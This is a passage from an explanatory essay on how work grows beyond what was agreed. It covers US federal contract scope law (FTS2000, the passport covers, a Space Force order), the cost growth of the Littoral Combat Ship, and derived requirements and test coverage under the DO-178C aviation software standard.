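The AIA form requires the builder's price proposal to list the drawings and specifications it is based on, along with the builder's assumptions. The owner then has the contract documents revised to include the agreed assumptions, and the builder must report any mismatch between those assumptions and the revised documents. In the laboratory project, one line giving the assumed capacity of the cooling plant would have prevented most of the argument, because the owner would have seen the figure before accepting the price and could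 have mentioned the freezers then.

The parties can also list the parts of the design that remain open. Clyde & Co's *Schedule of Derogations bites* (2026) describes a contract to refurbish the Baltic Exchange Building in London. The contract included a schedule of items for which the builder, Mace, would not accept design responsibility during an initial period of design development. Mace still had to ask a court to rule on what the schedule meant.

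## The scope test in United States federal contracts

A United States federal agency and its contractor can't always settle a question of scope by agreeing on a price, as Egger and Skanska could have done in any of their arguments about the chipboard factory. Even if both want an addition to their contract, a company that would have liked to bid for the extra work can object.

The Competition in Contracting Act requires agencies to buy through "full and open competition", with some exceptions. If an agency could add anything to a signed contract, it could hold a competition for office desks and later add an office building without giving builders a chance to bid. But holding a new competition for every change would make long contracts unworkable. In the 1993 federal appeals court decision *AT&T Communications, Inc. v. Wiltel, Inc.*, Judge Rader of the Federal Circuit observed that the Act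 sets no standard for deciding which changes require a new competition. Judges and other officials who hear these disputes have had to develop that standard themselves.

### What an agency may change on its own

Most federal contracts contain a Changes clause, which lets the contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the government, order certain changes without the contractor's agreement. Under a fixed-price contract for goods, the officer can change the drawings, designs or specifications of specially made items, the method of shipping or packing, and the place of delivery. If the change affects the cost or the time needed, the officer has to adjust the price, the delivery schedule or both, and the contractor normally has thirty days to ask for this. The contractor has to carry on with the work as changed, even while the two sides disagree about the adjustment.

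The officer's power stops at the contract's "general scope", an outer boundary that is wider than its exact terms. Federal contracts therefore need a category that the building contracts did not. Suppose an agency has ordered 500 steel lockers of a special design:

| Kind of work | Example | Who decides | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail within the existing terms | Choosing which machine cuts the steel | Contractor | Unchanged |
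| Change within the general scope | Fitting a stronger lock | Contracting officer | Adjusted |
| Work outside the scope | Furnishing a new barracks | Winner chosen by a new competition, unless an exception applies | New |

The clause currently exists in two versions. *52.243-1 Changes-Fixed-Price* (1987), in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), still permitted changes "within the general scope of this contract" in the edition that took effect in March 2026. The government began rewriting the whole regulation in 2025, and the model text in the Department of Energy's *Part 43* (2025) uses "within the scope of this contract" instead. Nearly all agencies have adopted the model texts without waiting for formal rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). By late September 2026, the FAR Council had begun eight of the twelve rulemakings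 that will make the rewrite permanent. That month's batch did not include Part 43, which covers contract modifications.

Dropping "general" probably doesn't narrow what an officer can order, though a contractor might argue that it does. The Department of Homeland Security lists plainer language among the aims of the rewrite, and the Department of Energy text still has "general scope" in the passage on how change orders work. In any case, the duty to hold a competition comes from an act of Congress, which rewriting the regulation can't change.

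### Cardinal change and material difference

A contractor who objects to a change can argue that it is a "cardinal change", one so large that it amounts to a different contract. The Federal Circuit took its definition from a 1978 case, in which the test was whether the contractor would have to perform "duties materially different from those originally bargained for". A cardinal change is a breach of contract, so the price adjustment in the Changes clause can't remedy it. The locker maker has agreed to fit whatever lock the officer wants and be paid the difference, but not to build a bank vault, even at a fair price.

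A competitor may instead complain that it never had the chance to bid. It has to show a "material difference" between the modified contract and the one companies competed for. It can take the complaint to GAO, which also decides disputes over federal purchasing. GAO normally doesn't review modifications or orders under existing contracts unless a company alleges that the work is out of scope. Under GAO's decision in *Anteon Corporation* (2004), evidence of a material difference includes changes in the type of work, the period of performance and the cost, along with the circumstances of the original competition. The overall question is whether potential bidders could reasonably have anticipated the change.

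The Federal Circuit acknowledged that the two tests overlap, but they protect different people. A modification generally needs no new competition if bidders would have expected the Changes clause to cover it. A contractor who stands to make a large profit from an addition has no reason to call it a cardinal change, so only the competitor's test is much use against an addition that the government and the contractor both want.

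A test of what bidders could have anticipated also puts more work within scope than a test of what is "reasonably inferable" from a set of drawings. The builder of the research laboratory had not priced a stone lobby, but might well have anticipated that the owner would ask for one later and pay for it.

### Faster circuits for a government network

In 1986 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, invited bids for FTS2000, a telecommunications system to serve the whole federal government for ten years. GSA's first stated objective was to obtain "a comprehensive set of telecommunications services", and it listed six services. One was dedicated transmission, a private line carrying voice and data from one point to another. GSA described analog, digital and T1 lines, which differed mainly in speed; T1 was the fastest, at 1.544 megabits per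 second.

AT&T and Sprint won contracts in late 1988, and AT&T got 60 percent of the work. In March 1992 AT&T offered a fourth kind of line, T3, which ran at 44.736 megabits per second. GSA decided that federal agencies needed it, and before the end of the month it had agreed to add twenty-one T3 circuits to AT&T's contract for about $100 million. WilTel, a rival, protested, and MCI, a subcontractor to the losing bidder in 1988, joined the protest.

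The protesters won at first. The board of contract appeals held that AT&T's contract allowed improvements only to the existing services, and that T3 was something new. It compared the costs of T3 and T1 lines. It also gave weight to the fact that bidders had offered T3 in the original competition and GSA had not accepted it.

AT&T and GSA appealed, and the Federal Circuit reversed. Judge Rader held that the board should have compared the whole contract before the modification with the whole contract after it. AT&T was supplying comprehensive telecommunications to the government both before and after. The contract invited suppliers to propose improvements for almost any purpose that would benefit the government, required an annual plan forecasting new services, and called for services as close as possible to those on the commercial market. T3 had become widely available commercially since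 the original competition. A bidder reading these contract terms in 1986 would have expected the next generation of lines to follow. GSA's failure to accept earlier offers of T3 gave bidders no information about scope, because GSA had not evaluated any of the optional extras that bidders proposed.

The outcome depended on how generally the judges described the approved work. T3 was an addition to a contract for three kinds of line, a better version of what AT&T already supplied under a contract for dedicated transmission, and barely a change to a contract for "comprehensive telecommunications services". Judge Wilcox refused to read the approved work so broadly in the chipboard factory case, where Egger wanted an early drawing of one foundation to cover a much larger one. The Federal Circuit had better grounds for a broad reading, because GSA had told bidders in writing to expect new technology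 and the contractor would be paid for supplying it.

The court's method is less convincing when applied to cost. The T3 circuits cost at most 2 percent of the $5 billion to $8 billion that AT&T's contract was then likely to be worth. Almost any single addition looks small next to a contract of that size, but fifty additions like this one would have cost $5 billion. Comparing whole contracts restrains growth only if each comparison starts from the original competition and counts every addition made since.

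### Smart cards and passport covers

GSA also had a contract with several companies for "smart cards", which are identity cards containing a computer chip. The contract set the terms on which agencies could later place orders for specific work, called task orders, but did not fix what they would buy. It therefore served as a coarse plan, and each task order was part of the detailed plan.

GSA's stated purposes were broad. It wanted a common system that would work across agencies, support a wide range of applications, and help control access to buildings and computers. But it defined the card exactly, as a credit-card-sized card (3.370 by 2.125 inches, and 0.030 inches thick) with a chip inside.

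In November 2003, GSA asked four of the contractors for chips embedded in the covers of a new electronic passport. It requested up to about 54 million cloth cover sheets, each large enough to make three passport covers, along with 1,000 passport readers, technical support, travel and 250 drums of adhesive. Anteon protested that these were not smart cards. The covers were a different size and material, they would go to every citizen with a passport rather than to government employees and similar groups, and the contract did not mention adhesive. GSA replied that the contract was meant to be flexible, and that a passport with a chip does the same job as a card with a chip, since both identify the bearer electronically.

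GAO accepted that the functions were similar but still ruled against GSA. The readers, technical support and inventory system appeared to be within the contract, which listed similar items, but the covers, chip assemblies, adhesive and travel were not. The deciding reason was that a manufacturer able to make cloth passport covers with chips in them would have had no reason to see a competition for plastic cards as its chance to sell 162 million covers. GAO recommended that GSA cancel the request and either hold a competition or formally justify not holding one.

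The point about who would carry the passports was weaker, because the smart card contract listed the groups that could use the cards "at a minimum", which normally allows for more. GAO said only, in a footnote, that the order might exceed the contract in this respect too.

The two cases show that the size of a technical difference is a poor guide to scope. T3 was within scope even though, by the court's figure, it was 28 times faster than T1. The passport chip did much the same thing as the card chip but was out of scope. The companies that could supply T3 were in the business covered by the FTS2000 competition, but makers of passport covers could reasonably have ignored a competition for cards.

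### A Space Force order in 2026

A recent decision applies the test to a detailed plan almost line by line. In 2022 the Air Force set up a purchasing agreement, worth up to $5.7 billion over up to ten years, with a team of ten contractors led by CACI. The agreement's first phase, "Wave 1", covered a help desk, staff devices such as laptops, phones and printers, and the protection of those devices and their data. In May 2026 the Space Force used it to give one team member, Vision, an order for computer services at Los Angeles Air Force Base without a separate competition. Ares, a subcontractor on the previous contract there, protested.

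GAO's *Ares Enterprise, LLC* (2026) compares the disputed tasks with the passages that the contracting officer relied on:

| Task in the order | Passage the contracting officer relied on | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Run servers, storage networks and backup power | Supporting and protecting users' devices | Outside |
| Manage records and help answer freedom of information requests | Managing service requests; retaining data on users' devices | Outside |
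| Maintain and improve existing applications | Planning and managing computer services | Within |
| Write new applications | Engineering and transition services | Outside |
| Run the security of an intelligence network | Protecting users' devices; managing configurations | Outside |

The contracting officer's main argument for including the servers was that the agreement did not exclude any specific device. It covered "endpoints", which the officer took to mean the base's entire computer infrastructure. But under the section on protection, Wave 1 would concentrate on users' devices and their data, and other services would come in future waves. GAO read the task in that context and called the officer's interpretation unreasonable. The result is close to the rule in the 1996 PMBOK Guide that anything the plan doesn't include is out of scope, though GAO relied on this particular agreement rather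 than a general presumption.

The agreement also said that contractors would provide engineering services "to perform support tasks not already defined". Read literally, this would cover nearly anything. GAO refused to treat it as a general exception to the limits on scope, and relied on its decision in *DynCorp International LLC* (2010), another case in which orders had gone beyond their parent contracts.

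The contracting officer's technical representative had nearly caught the problem beforehand. The representative doubted whether records and knowledge management belonged in the order, and asked both the officer in charge of the agreement and CACI, which would gain from a wider reading of the agreement. Both said the work belonged there. Ares complained of a conflict of interest, and GAO dismissed the complaint because the Space Force had known that CACI's briefing was promotional. The representative's doubt was still justified, and an opinion from someone with less to gain than CACI would have been more useful.

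The protest also depended on luck. Ares heard about the order because recruiters working for Vision had begun approaching its employees. Some tasks stayed in the order only because Ares did not argue against them properly. For example, its challenge to the task of supporting contract-writing software failed because Ares barely responded to the agency's explanation, so the ruling is poor evidence that the task was within scope.

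GAO recommended that the Space Force end the order and hold an open competition. It also found that the Space Force had not met a separate requirement to show that the order was within the scope of Vision's underlying government contract.

### The cost of broad wording

Judge Rader wrote in the FTS2000 case that "a broad original competition may validate a broader range of later modifications". An agency that describes the work more generally at the start can therefore add more to it later without holding a new competition.

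The company moving its customer database would have the same problem if its approver had accepted "comprehensive data services, with improvements as they become available" instead of the five lines. The team could redesign the records, email the customers and switch on the outside analytics service without exceeding the approval. Checking each step of the detailed plan against the coarse one would be useless, because hardly any step could fail.

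A contract's breadth can also weaken the specific terms that remain. In another FTS2000 protest, which the Federal Circuit discussed, MCI objected when GSA bought lines connecting more than two points at once, although the contract defined dedicated transmission as "point-to-point". The board allowed the addition, giving more weight to the bidders' expectations than to the definition. It found that all the bidders had believed that the winners would supply virtually every long-distance service on the market and that the loser would be more or less shut out for ten years. This makes the test partly circular, because if bidders expect an agency to add whatever it wants, nearly any addition counts as anticipated.

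Broad wording still has some limit. In 1997 GAO ruled against a modification to the same AT&T contract, as Nextgov's *MCI wins protest against AT&T* (1997) reported. AT&T was to improve the reliability of NASA's networks, and MCI argued that this would give AT&T "total responsibility for all NASA equipment and circuits". GAO acknowledged that the contract was broad but found that the modification went beyond it. Relying on that limit is risky for a protester, however. Eleven days after the passport decision, GAO's *Computers Universal, Inc* (2004) rejected a complaint that the Army had bought services outside another broadly worded contract.

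Agencies have good reasons for writing broadly. In 1986 GSA could hardly have listed every service the government would need over the next decade, and holding a new competition for each faster circuit would have taken time and money. The smart card contract suggests a compromise: state the purposes broadly and define the product exactly. Its description of uses could have covered a passport, but a passport didn't fit the dimensions it set for the card. The "point-to-point" case shows that a definition doesn't always prevent later additions, so an approver who cares about a particular limit would do better to state that nobody may exceed it without permission.

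A broad approval also postpones the decision about whether the government wants a particular piece of work. GSA made that decision for the T3 circuits before adding them to the contract, when it examined AT&T's proposal and concluded that agencies needed them. If officials approve later orders just because the contract already covers them, nobody decides whether the government wants the work.

### Work that grows without a recorded decision

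The disputes over T3, passports and Space Force servers all began with a written addition that someone could compare with the original contract. Work can also grow through conversation. An agency's engineer might tell the locker maker in a weekly call that the paint should withstand salt spray. The contractor switches to a more expensive paint to keep its customer happy, and no one amends the contract.

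American lawyers call this a constructive change. If a contractor does work beyond the contract's requirements because of informal direction or some fault on the government's side, the law may treat the result as if the contracting officer had issued a change order. The contractor can then claim payment, although it usually has to show that someone with authority gave or accepted the direction. The parties may not have noticed any change at the time. If the contract asked for a "durable finish", the engineer on the telephone call may have thought the salt spray explained "durable", while the contractor may have thought it was a new requirement.

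The sales staff's web page in the New Energy case came about in much the same way. Federal rules try to prevent this by separating the people who may discuss the work from the people who may change it. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten part on contract modifications, only a contracting officer may sign a modification for the government. Other officials must not lead the contractor to believe they have that authority, and must not "direct or encourage" work that a modification should cover.

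A Navy task order published by CACI (2020) applies the same division. The Navy's manager for the order gives technical direction and monitors quality, but can't direct work beyond the written statement of work. If the contractor believes the manager has asked for something outside the order, it must promptly notify the contracting officer.

The rewritten rules let the government answer such a notice in three ways. It can confirm that the request is a change and plan how to pay for it, cancel the request, or tell the contractor that it doesn't consider the request a change. With the salt-resistant paint, any of these would be better than silence, because the contractor would know the government's position before buying the paint.

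The notice process depends on the contractor recognizing changes and being willing to report them. Contractors who never send a formal notice may do a lot of unpaid work, though sending one after every telephone call will soon annoy the people they work with. The regulation also offers a more detailed notice clause, which is optional for contracting officers. It is meant mainly for research, development and supply contracts for major weapon systems, and officers normally leave it out of contracts expected to be worth less than $1 million.

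Informal additions to a contract's scope are even harder for competitors to challenge. GAO could check the Space Force order against the purchasing agreement because both were in writing. When a contractor takes on extra work after a telephone call, competitors have no order to read and will probably never hear about the work.

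## The Littoral Combat Ship and design rules completed after the contract

Even when an addition is in writing, people can disagree about whether it changed the work. In May 2004 the United States Navy signed contracts for the first Littoral Combat Ships, which are small, fast warships for coastal waters. Companies had designed and priced the ships while the Navy was still drafting the Naval Vessel Rules, the technical rules the ships had to meet. The contracts came with a change procedure and monthly cost reports. Nearly three years later, the Navy and Lockheed Martin, which led one of the two building teams, still disagreed about how much the final rules had changed the ship.

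### A fast schedule and a late rulebook

The Navy once had a kind of building code for warships, called the general specifications. Budget cuts left it out of date, and the Navy cancelled it in 1998. In 2003 the Navy began writing a replacement with the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets standards for commercial ships. Vice Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose command set the Navy's technical standards, gave this account at a February 2007 hearing, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Oversight of the U.S. Navy's Littoral Combat System* (2008).

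The Navy's leaders wanted the new ship quickly, to deal with mines, submarines and small attack boats close to shore. They allowed 24 months to build each one, although five years or more had become normal. The designs started from commercial high-speed ferries.

Lockheed submitted its bid in January 2004. O'Rourke (2007), in *Navy Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) Program*, a report written for Congress, gives Lockheed's account that it based the design on the Bureau's rules for high-speed naval craft and on a draft of the Naval Vessel Rules. Events then moved fast:

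- **21 May 2004:** The final rules carry this date.
- **27 May 2004:** The Navy awards contracts to teams led by Lockheed and General Dynamics, each with its own design.
- **3 June 2004:** At the first meeting under the contract, Lockheed learns that the final rules apply. By its account, they include 23 major sections that nobody had released before.
- **12 June 2004:** Lockheed repeats the preliminary design review it had held six months earlier.
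- **February 2005:** A shipyard in Marinette, Wisconsin, starts building Lockheed's first ship, LCS-1, before the design is finished.
- **October 2005:** The Navy approves a new baseline for LCS-1, which moves delivery from December 2006 to June 2007.
- **January 2007:** The Navy announces large overruns on LCS-1 and stops work on Lockheed's second ship, LCS-3. It cancels that ship in April.

According to Lockheed, the final rules affected 75 percent of the design products it had already completed, required about 25 percent more drawings, and called for sturdier construction and more capable components in places. The company had to renegotiate many fixed-price contracts with suppliers, which raised the cost of switchboards, navigation systems and the machinery controls. Sullivan said that turning a ferry design into a warship required new hull structure, auxiliary systems and electronics,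 among other changes.

| | LCS-1 (Lockheed) | LCS-2 (General Dynamics) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate in the budget of early 2005 | $212.5 million | $256.5 million |
| Estimate in the budget of February 2006 | $274.5 million | $278.1 million |
| Estimate in early 2007 | $350–375 million for shipyard construction alone | No separate figure published |
| Progress by mid-2007 | Delivery expected in mid-2008 | Roughly a year behind LCS-1 |

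O'Rourke calculated that LCS-1 could cost more than $400 million once management costs and an allowance for changes were added. The Navy put the overrun on the two ships at between 50 and 75 percent, depending on the baseline. For example, a $400 million ship is 88 percent over the first estimate in the table but 46 percent over the second.

### Did the rules change the ship?

The Navy argued that the rules spelled out a standard the bidders already knew they had to meet. Its invitation to bid called for ships built to the Bureau's guide for naval vessels, and one of the four technical factors in the competition was whether a company could produce a design that would pass certification. In a statement that O'Rourke reprints, the Navy added that both teams had followed the drafting of the rules and had access to the interim criteria. Rear Admiral Charles Hamilton, who was in charge of buying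 the ships, testified that the companies had helped to write the rules and had assured the Navy, in writing and in person, that they understood them.

Sullivan also challenged Lockheed's claim that the final rules contained more than 14,000 new technical requirements. Sullivan said that searching the document for words such as "shall" and "will" would produce that number, but about 5,000 of the results were in sections that did not apply to this ship. Another 8,000 were in sections that had predecessors, such as the old general specifications or an industry standard. That left 800 to 1,000 real changes, which Sullivan conceded was still a big number.

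This subtraction helps the Navy less than it seems to. A requirement's forerunner in specifications cancelled in 1998 shows what the Navy used to demand of its warships, but Lockheed had priced a ship derived from a ferry. To find out which requirements were new to Lockheed, someone would have to compare the final rules with the draft and the high-speed craft rules behind its January bid. Fred Moosally, who headed the Lockheed division responsible, gave the hearing Lockheed's count of about 12,690 requirements that applied to LCS-1, but the design may already have satisfied some of them.

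Some of the best evidence that the rules changed the work the companies had priced came from the Navy. Sullivan testified that the ship in the bid was "not the same ship that we are buying today". The Navy had assumed that the companies' designs reflected the draft rules, and discovered only after the award that many of the provisions were missing. It also negotiated engineering change proposals with both companies to address the rules, which suggests that the original price had not covered everything. A Senate committee report that O'Rourke quotes also refers to "changes to Navy requirements".

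The two positions are partly about different kinds of requirements, operational and technical. Rear Admiral Barry McCullough, who was responsible for what surface ships had to be able to do, testified that the operational requirements had never changed, and Moosally agreed that the new requirements were technical. The Navy was still getting a fast ship for hunting mines near shore, but not the ship in Lockheed's January bid at the January price, so whether it was getting what had been approved depends on which of these was approved. The bidders had fair warning that a warship standard was coming, but they could hardly have priced sections they had not yet seen.

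The label had less effect on who paid than it did at the chipboard factory, because these were cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee. But part of Lockheed's fee depended on keeping costs below a threshold, and both sides had reputations to protect in front of Congress.

### The changes went through a procedure

Lockheed and the Navy identified these changes, negotiated them and reset the schedule, so they were not constructive changes, which happen without a formal order. By PMI's procedural definition, much of this growth looks more like managed change than scope creep. But they priced the changes too low. Moosally admitted that Lockheed had not included the full cost of the rules in its roughly 600 change proposals. He gave the example of a replacement pump that has to face the other way, which can mean moving the pipes and then the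 hangers that hold them. A proposal that priced the pump correctly could still omit the cost of moving the pipes and hangers.

The Navy had chances to save money by relaxing requirements. Lockheed reported that the two sides spent 18 months examining ways to cut as much as $60 million, and that the Navy rejected many of Lockheed's suggestions because they might reduce performance. The Navy may have been right to refuse, but Congress, which had approved the money, had also capped the fifth and sixth ships at $220 million each, plus adjustments. Members had heard that this was achievable.

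Lockheed sent the Navy a cost report every month, but Delores Etter, the Navy's senior purchasing official, did not receive a briefing on the worsening trend until November 2006, two months before the public announcement. Etter told the committee that different people had seen parts of the problem, but the Navy had no process for putting them together. Representative Joe Sestak described a "conspiracy of optimism" in which builders overestimate what they can do and naval officers believe them because it makes the budget work.

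### Low estimates, late gears and an unfinished design

The early estimates were too low even without the new rules. The budget of early 2005 left out inflation, program management costs and an allowance for changes, all of which the Navy normally includes. In early 2006 the Navy said these omissions explained most of the increase in the next budget. A year later it told Congress it had raised LCS-1's figure in that budget to cover the new rules and a problem with the gears. Both explanations may be partly true, but the published accounts do not show how much of the extra $62 million each explains.

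The problem with the gears had nothing to do with the rules. The gears connect the engines to the waterjets that drive the ship, and manufacturing mistakes set construction back by 27 weeks. The supplier paid to correct its own work, but the shipyard had to build other parts of the ship out of order while it waited. Representative Roscoe Bartlett had heard that this added $26 million. Steel was also a problem, because the Army needed the same special steel to armour its vehicles and steel prices in general had more than doubled in three years.

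The Navy also thought the shipyard had performed badly, particularly after the launch in September 2006. Richard McCreary, the yard's general manager, called its productivity "an eight percent problem" and attributed the rest of its poor results to work done out of order and to recurring extra work, much of it caused by the design rules.

Navy and industry witnesses agreed that building the ship before finishing the design had raised its cost. If a rule changes while a pipe exists only on paper, someone redraws the pipe, but once the pipe is inside a hull, workers may have to cut it out and fit another, and nearby pipes and cables may be in the way. Much of the extra cost arose because construction began before the rules were settled, so it can't be neatly divided between the early start and the rule changes.

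A later GAO review of the Littoral Combat Ship program found continuing problems from designing, building and testing at the same time. By 2024 the Navy had again started building a ship before completing its design. This time it was the first Constellation-class frigate, and GAO reported an expected delay of at least three years.

### How much of the growth came from the rules?

Nobody at the hearing put a dollar figure on the rules, and Etter said the Navy was still trying to work out how much each cause had contributed. A rough calculation can limit the range. Sullivan said the Navy underestimates the first ship of a class by about 20 percent on average. An error of that size would have raised the cost of LCS-1 from $212.5 million to about $255 million, and the gears would have brought it to $281 million. If the ship cost $400 million, that leaves $119 million for the rules, the price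 of steel, the early start, the shipyard's performance and any unusually large omissions from the first budget. The rules account for an unknown part of that remainder, which would be larger if the ship cost more.

General Dynamics had about 18 months between receiving the rules and starting to build LCS-2, twice as long as Lockheed had, and the faulty gears were on Lockheed's ship. The Senate committee nevertheless reported that LCS-2 appeared to have similar cost problems, so the gears and Lockheed's unusually short preparation time can't fully explain them. Both ships had to meet the new rules and started from ambitious prices, so comparing them doesn't show which of those mattered more.

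The later ships present the same difficulty. Lockheed expected the gear trouble and other first-ship problems to disappear, but it expected the rules to keep adding cost because each sturdier ship needs more material and better components. Costs did stay high. In May 2007 the Navy was reportedly preparing to ask Congress to raise the limit on the fifth and sixth ships to $460 million each. In 2010 GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* described recurring cost growth and delays, and gCaptain's *Builders Escape Most Costs as Navy on the Hook* later reported GAO's average of $478 million a ship, against an initial estimate of about $220 million. One badly made set of gears doesn't explain high costs on ships built years later, but either a tougher design or an unrealistic initial price could.

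### Sorting changed requirements from poor estimates

RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* sorted the cost growth of 35 mature programs into four categories: errors in estimation and scheduling, decisions by the government, financial matters, and miscellaneous causes. It attributed more than two-thirds of the average growth to decisions, most of which changed the quantity bought, the requirements or the schedule. That category includes decisions to buy more aircraft of an unchanged design, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure growth from changed requirements alone.

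Several causes of the growth in LCS-1 could go into more than one of RAND's categories:

| Cause | Possible category | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Final Naval Vessel Rules | Government decision or estimating error | Whether bidders should have priced the rules from the drafts |
| 24-month construction schedule | Scheduling error or government decision | Whether leaders misjudged the time needed or knowingly took the risk |
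| Costs left out of the first budget | Estimating error | Very little |
| Faulty gears | Miscellaneous or scheduling error | Whether a sound schedule would have allowed for a late part |

The argument between Lockheed and the Navy is about the first row. If the design rules changed the work, their cost is requirements growth, and the original estimate may have been reasonable for the original ship. If the rules only spelled out a known standard, the same cost is evidence of a poor estimate. An analyst has to decide what the companies had agreed to build before classifying the cost.

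RAND's data came from Selected Acquisition Reports, the regular cost reports on major weapon programs. *Complexity in an Unexpected Place* (2020), an article in the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal*, suggests adding a "requirements" category to these reports. Design changes needed to meet the original requirements would stay under "engineering", and changes caused by new performance requirements would go under the new category. According to the article, program managers would probably not use the categories accurately, because they have strong incentives to blame new requirements for all growth and are often honestly confused about which requirements were in the baseline, especially if someone has reset it.

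The Navy reset LCS-1's baseline in October 2005, partly to absorb the cost of the rules. A comparison that starts from that date treats the rules as part of the plan and counts only the effects that Lockheed and the Navy had not foreseen.

The Navy could have gotten much better evidence by asking Lockheed, before signing, to price the same ship under both the draft rules and the final rules. But Lockheed needed months to work out how the rules would affect its design, and the Navy's leaders thought the need was too urgent to delay the contract. By mid-2007 they expected LCS-1 to be about eighteen months late.

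## Derived requirements in aviation software

Engineers who write aircraft software are supposed to mark new requirements as they write them, whereas Lockheed and the Navy argued afterward about which of the ship's requirements were new. The engineers may add a requirement that goes beyond the higher-level ones, but they have to identify it, justify it and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

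### From the aircraft system to the code

Aviation authorities around the world evaluate aircraft software against DO-178C, a standard that the U.S. organization RTCA published in 2011. The standard isn't free, and *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes joining RTCA just to get access.

Under DO-178C, engineers work from general requirements to specific ones, and then write the code. For a heater that keeps ice off an aircraft's airspeed probe, a system requirement might be that ice must never block the probe in flight, and software does part of that job. High-level requirements describe how the software must behave as seen from the rest of the system, such as switching the heater on in cold air. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them, as the president of a software verification company explains in Electronic Design's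 *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*.

Each level must trace to the one above it, which means that engineers record links in both directions between each detailed item and the item it serves. They must also show that the detailed level is a satisfactory refinement of the higher one. Computer scientists define refinement mathematically, but here reviewers mostly judge it by reading. Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate ’78* that software could satisfy all its high-level requirements and still fail to do its job if those requirements were a poor refinement of the system's requirements.

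The amount of work depends on how serious the effects of a fault could be. *DesCert* (2022) lists five levels, from A, where a fault could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect. Passenger entertainment is usually at level E, for which DO-178C sets no objectives.

### Requirements that nobody above asked for

DO-178C (2011) defines a derived requirement as one that arises during software development and either does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement or specifies behaviour beyond what the higher levels specify. The second condition is new in this edition. The Federal Aviation Administration's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the engineers who review software for the agency, lists it as a change that makes the definition more precise.

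In aviation, derived requirements come from development decisions other than decisions to refine a requirement, so "derived" is an antonym of "refined", as Holloway (2019) explains in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*. The name is confusing because this is nearly the opposite of the word's normal meaning, which suggests that one thing follows from another. Jama Software's *Requirements traceability links in the requirements chain part 1* (2022) uses "derived" in roughly the normal sense. In its example, a car that has to go very fast also has to be light, so lightness is a derived requirement.

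Engineers can hardly avoid derived requirements. Suppose the processor chosen for the probe heater restarts itself unless the software resets a timer every second. The software then needs a requirement to reset the timer, which nobody writing the requirement about ice on the probe could have foreseen.

DO-178C allows derived requirements under certain conditions. According to the FAA guide, engineers should define each derived high-level requirement along with the reason it exists, and provide it to the people responsible for the system, including those who carry out the safety assessment. Under the guide, FAA reviewers should also look for explicit feedback from the system side, so a company can't treat the lack of a reply as approval.

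Derived requirements should go to the safety assessment because safety analysts start from what the system is meant to do and work out how it could fail. If a programmer adds a function, the analysts may never have considered its failures. The programmer is also badly placed to consider them, since someone who knows the heater's code in detail may know little about what pilots do when their airspeed reading is wrong.

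### Five requirements for a probe heater

Suppose that the heater's software has four high-level requirements:

- H1: Switch the heater on when the outside air is below 5 °C.
- H2: Keep the probe below 200 °C.
- H3: Warn the pilots within five seconds if the heater fails.
- H4: Record heater failures for technicians.

The engineers then write five low-level requirements:

| Low-level requirement | Traces to |
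|---|---|
| L1: Read the outside temperature ten times a second | H1 |
| L2: Switch the heater on after three readings in a row below 5 °C | H1 |
| L3: Switch the heater off when the probe reaches 180 °C | H2 |
| L4: Write each heater failure to the maintenance log | H4 |
| L5: In maintenance mode, switch the heater on or off when a technician commands it, whatever the temperature | Nothing |

A reviewer tracing downwards starts from each high-level requirement and looks for the low-level requirements that implement it. H3, the pilots' warning, has none, so programmers who correctly implemented L1 to L5 would still deliver software without the warning.

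When the engineers trace the low-level requirements upwards, they find that L5, the maintenance mode, has no parent. NASA's software engineering handbook warns that extra requirements can bring in unnecessary features, which add complexity and more places for problems to occur. But a technician needs the maintenance mode to test the heater on a warm day. The engineers label L5 as derived, write down that reason and send it to the safety analysts.

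The analysts might notice that a technician could switch the heater off, forget to leave maintenance mode and send the aircraft out. Ice could then block the probe in flight and give the pilots a false airspeed. The analysts could accept L5 provided that the software leaves maintenance mode as soon as the aircraft's weight comes off its wheels. That condition becomes a requirement too, with its own tests.

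The lack of a parent requirement is enough to send L5 for review, where the reviewers ask how it could affect the aircraft. Nobody has to decide whether a maintenance mode is part of controlling a heater. In the building and government contracts, expert witnesses and judges were needed to settle that kind of question.

Some requirements are hard to classify as derived or not. L2 requires three readings in a row, and H1 doesn't. One engineer could say that L2 only clarifies what "below 5 °C" means when a sensor occasionally gives a false reading. Another could say that it adds a delay nobody asked for. At ten readings a second, the delay is about 0.3 seconds, which hardly matters. If L2 required 3,000 readings, the heater would wait five minutes while ice formed. The form of the requirement would be the same, so engineers have to consider its effect to classify it. In a 2005 industry survey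 for the FAA, several respondents asked for more guidance on what counts as a derived requirement.

### Code that no test exercises

Tracing requirements won't reveal a function that a programmer added directly to the code, so engineers look for such functions with structural coverage analysis. They first write tests from the requirements alone, a rule that *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) sets out. Then they run the tests and record which code the tests exercise.

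The required test coverage rises with the danger. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, engineers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the code switches the heater on when the air is cold and the probe is not too hot, they need tests in which only the air temperature changes the outcome, and others in which only the probe temperature does.

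Suppose nobody wrote L5 down, but a programmer built the maintenance mode anyway. No test would put the software into that mode, so its code would show up as unexercised. The engineers would then have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement. The code may be deactivated, meaning the designers included it deliberately but do not intend it to run in this aircraft. Or it may be extraneous, which the FAA guide defines as code that does not trace to any system or software requirement. Engineers normally have to remove extraneous code.

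A team could also close the gap by writing L5 afterwards and adding a test for it. This is legitimate if the team labels the new requirement as derived and sends it to the safety analysts. Otherwise, the team reaches 100 percent coverage with a requirement that is as unexplained as the code was.

Coverage analysis misses two of the most important faults. It can't find the missing warning to pilots, because there is no code for the tests to miss. It can also miss an unrequested action that runs alongside a requested one. Suppose the routine that switches the heater on also always sends the aircraft's position to the manufacturer. Every test of L2 will run the whole routine, and will pass because it checks only that the heater came on. To catch the transmission, someone has to read the code and check whether anything in L2 requires it.

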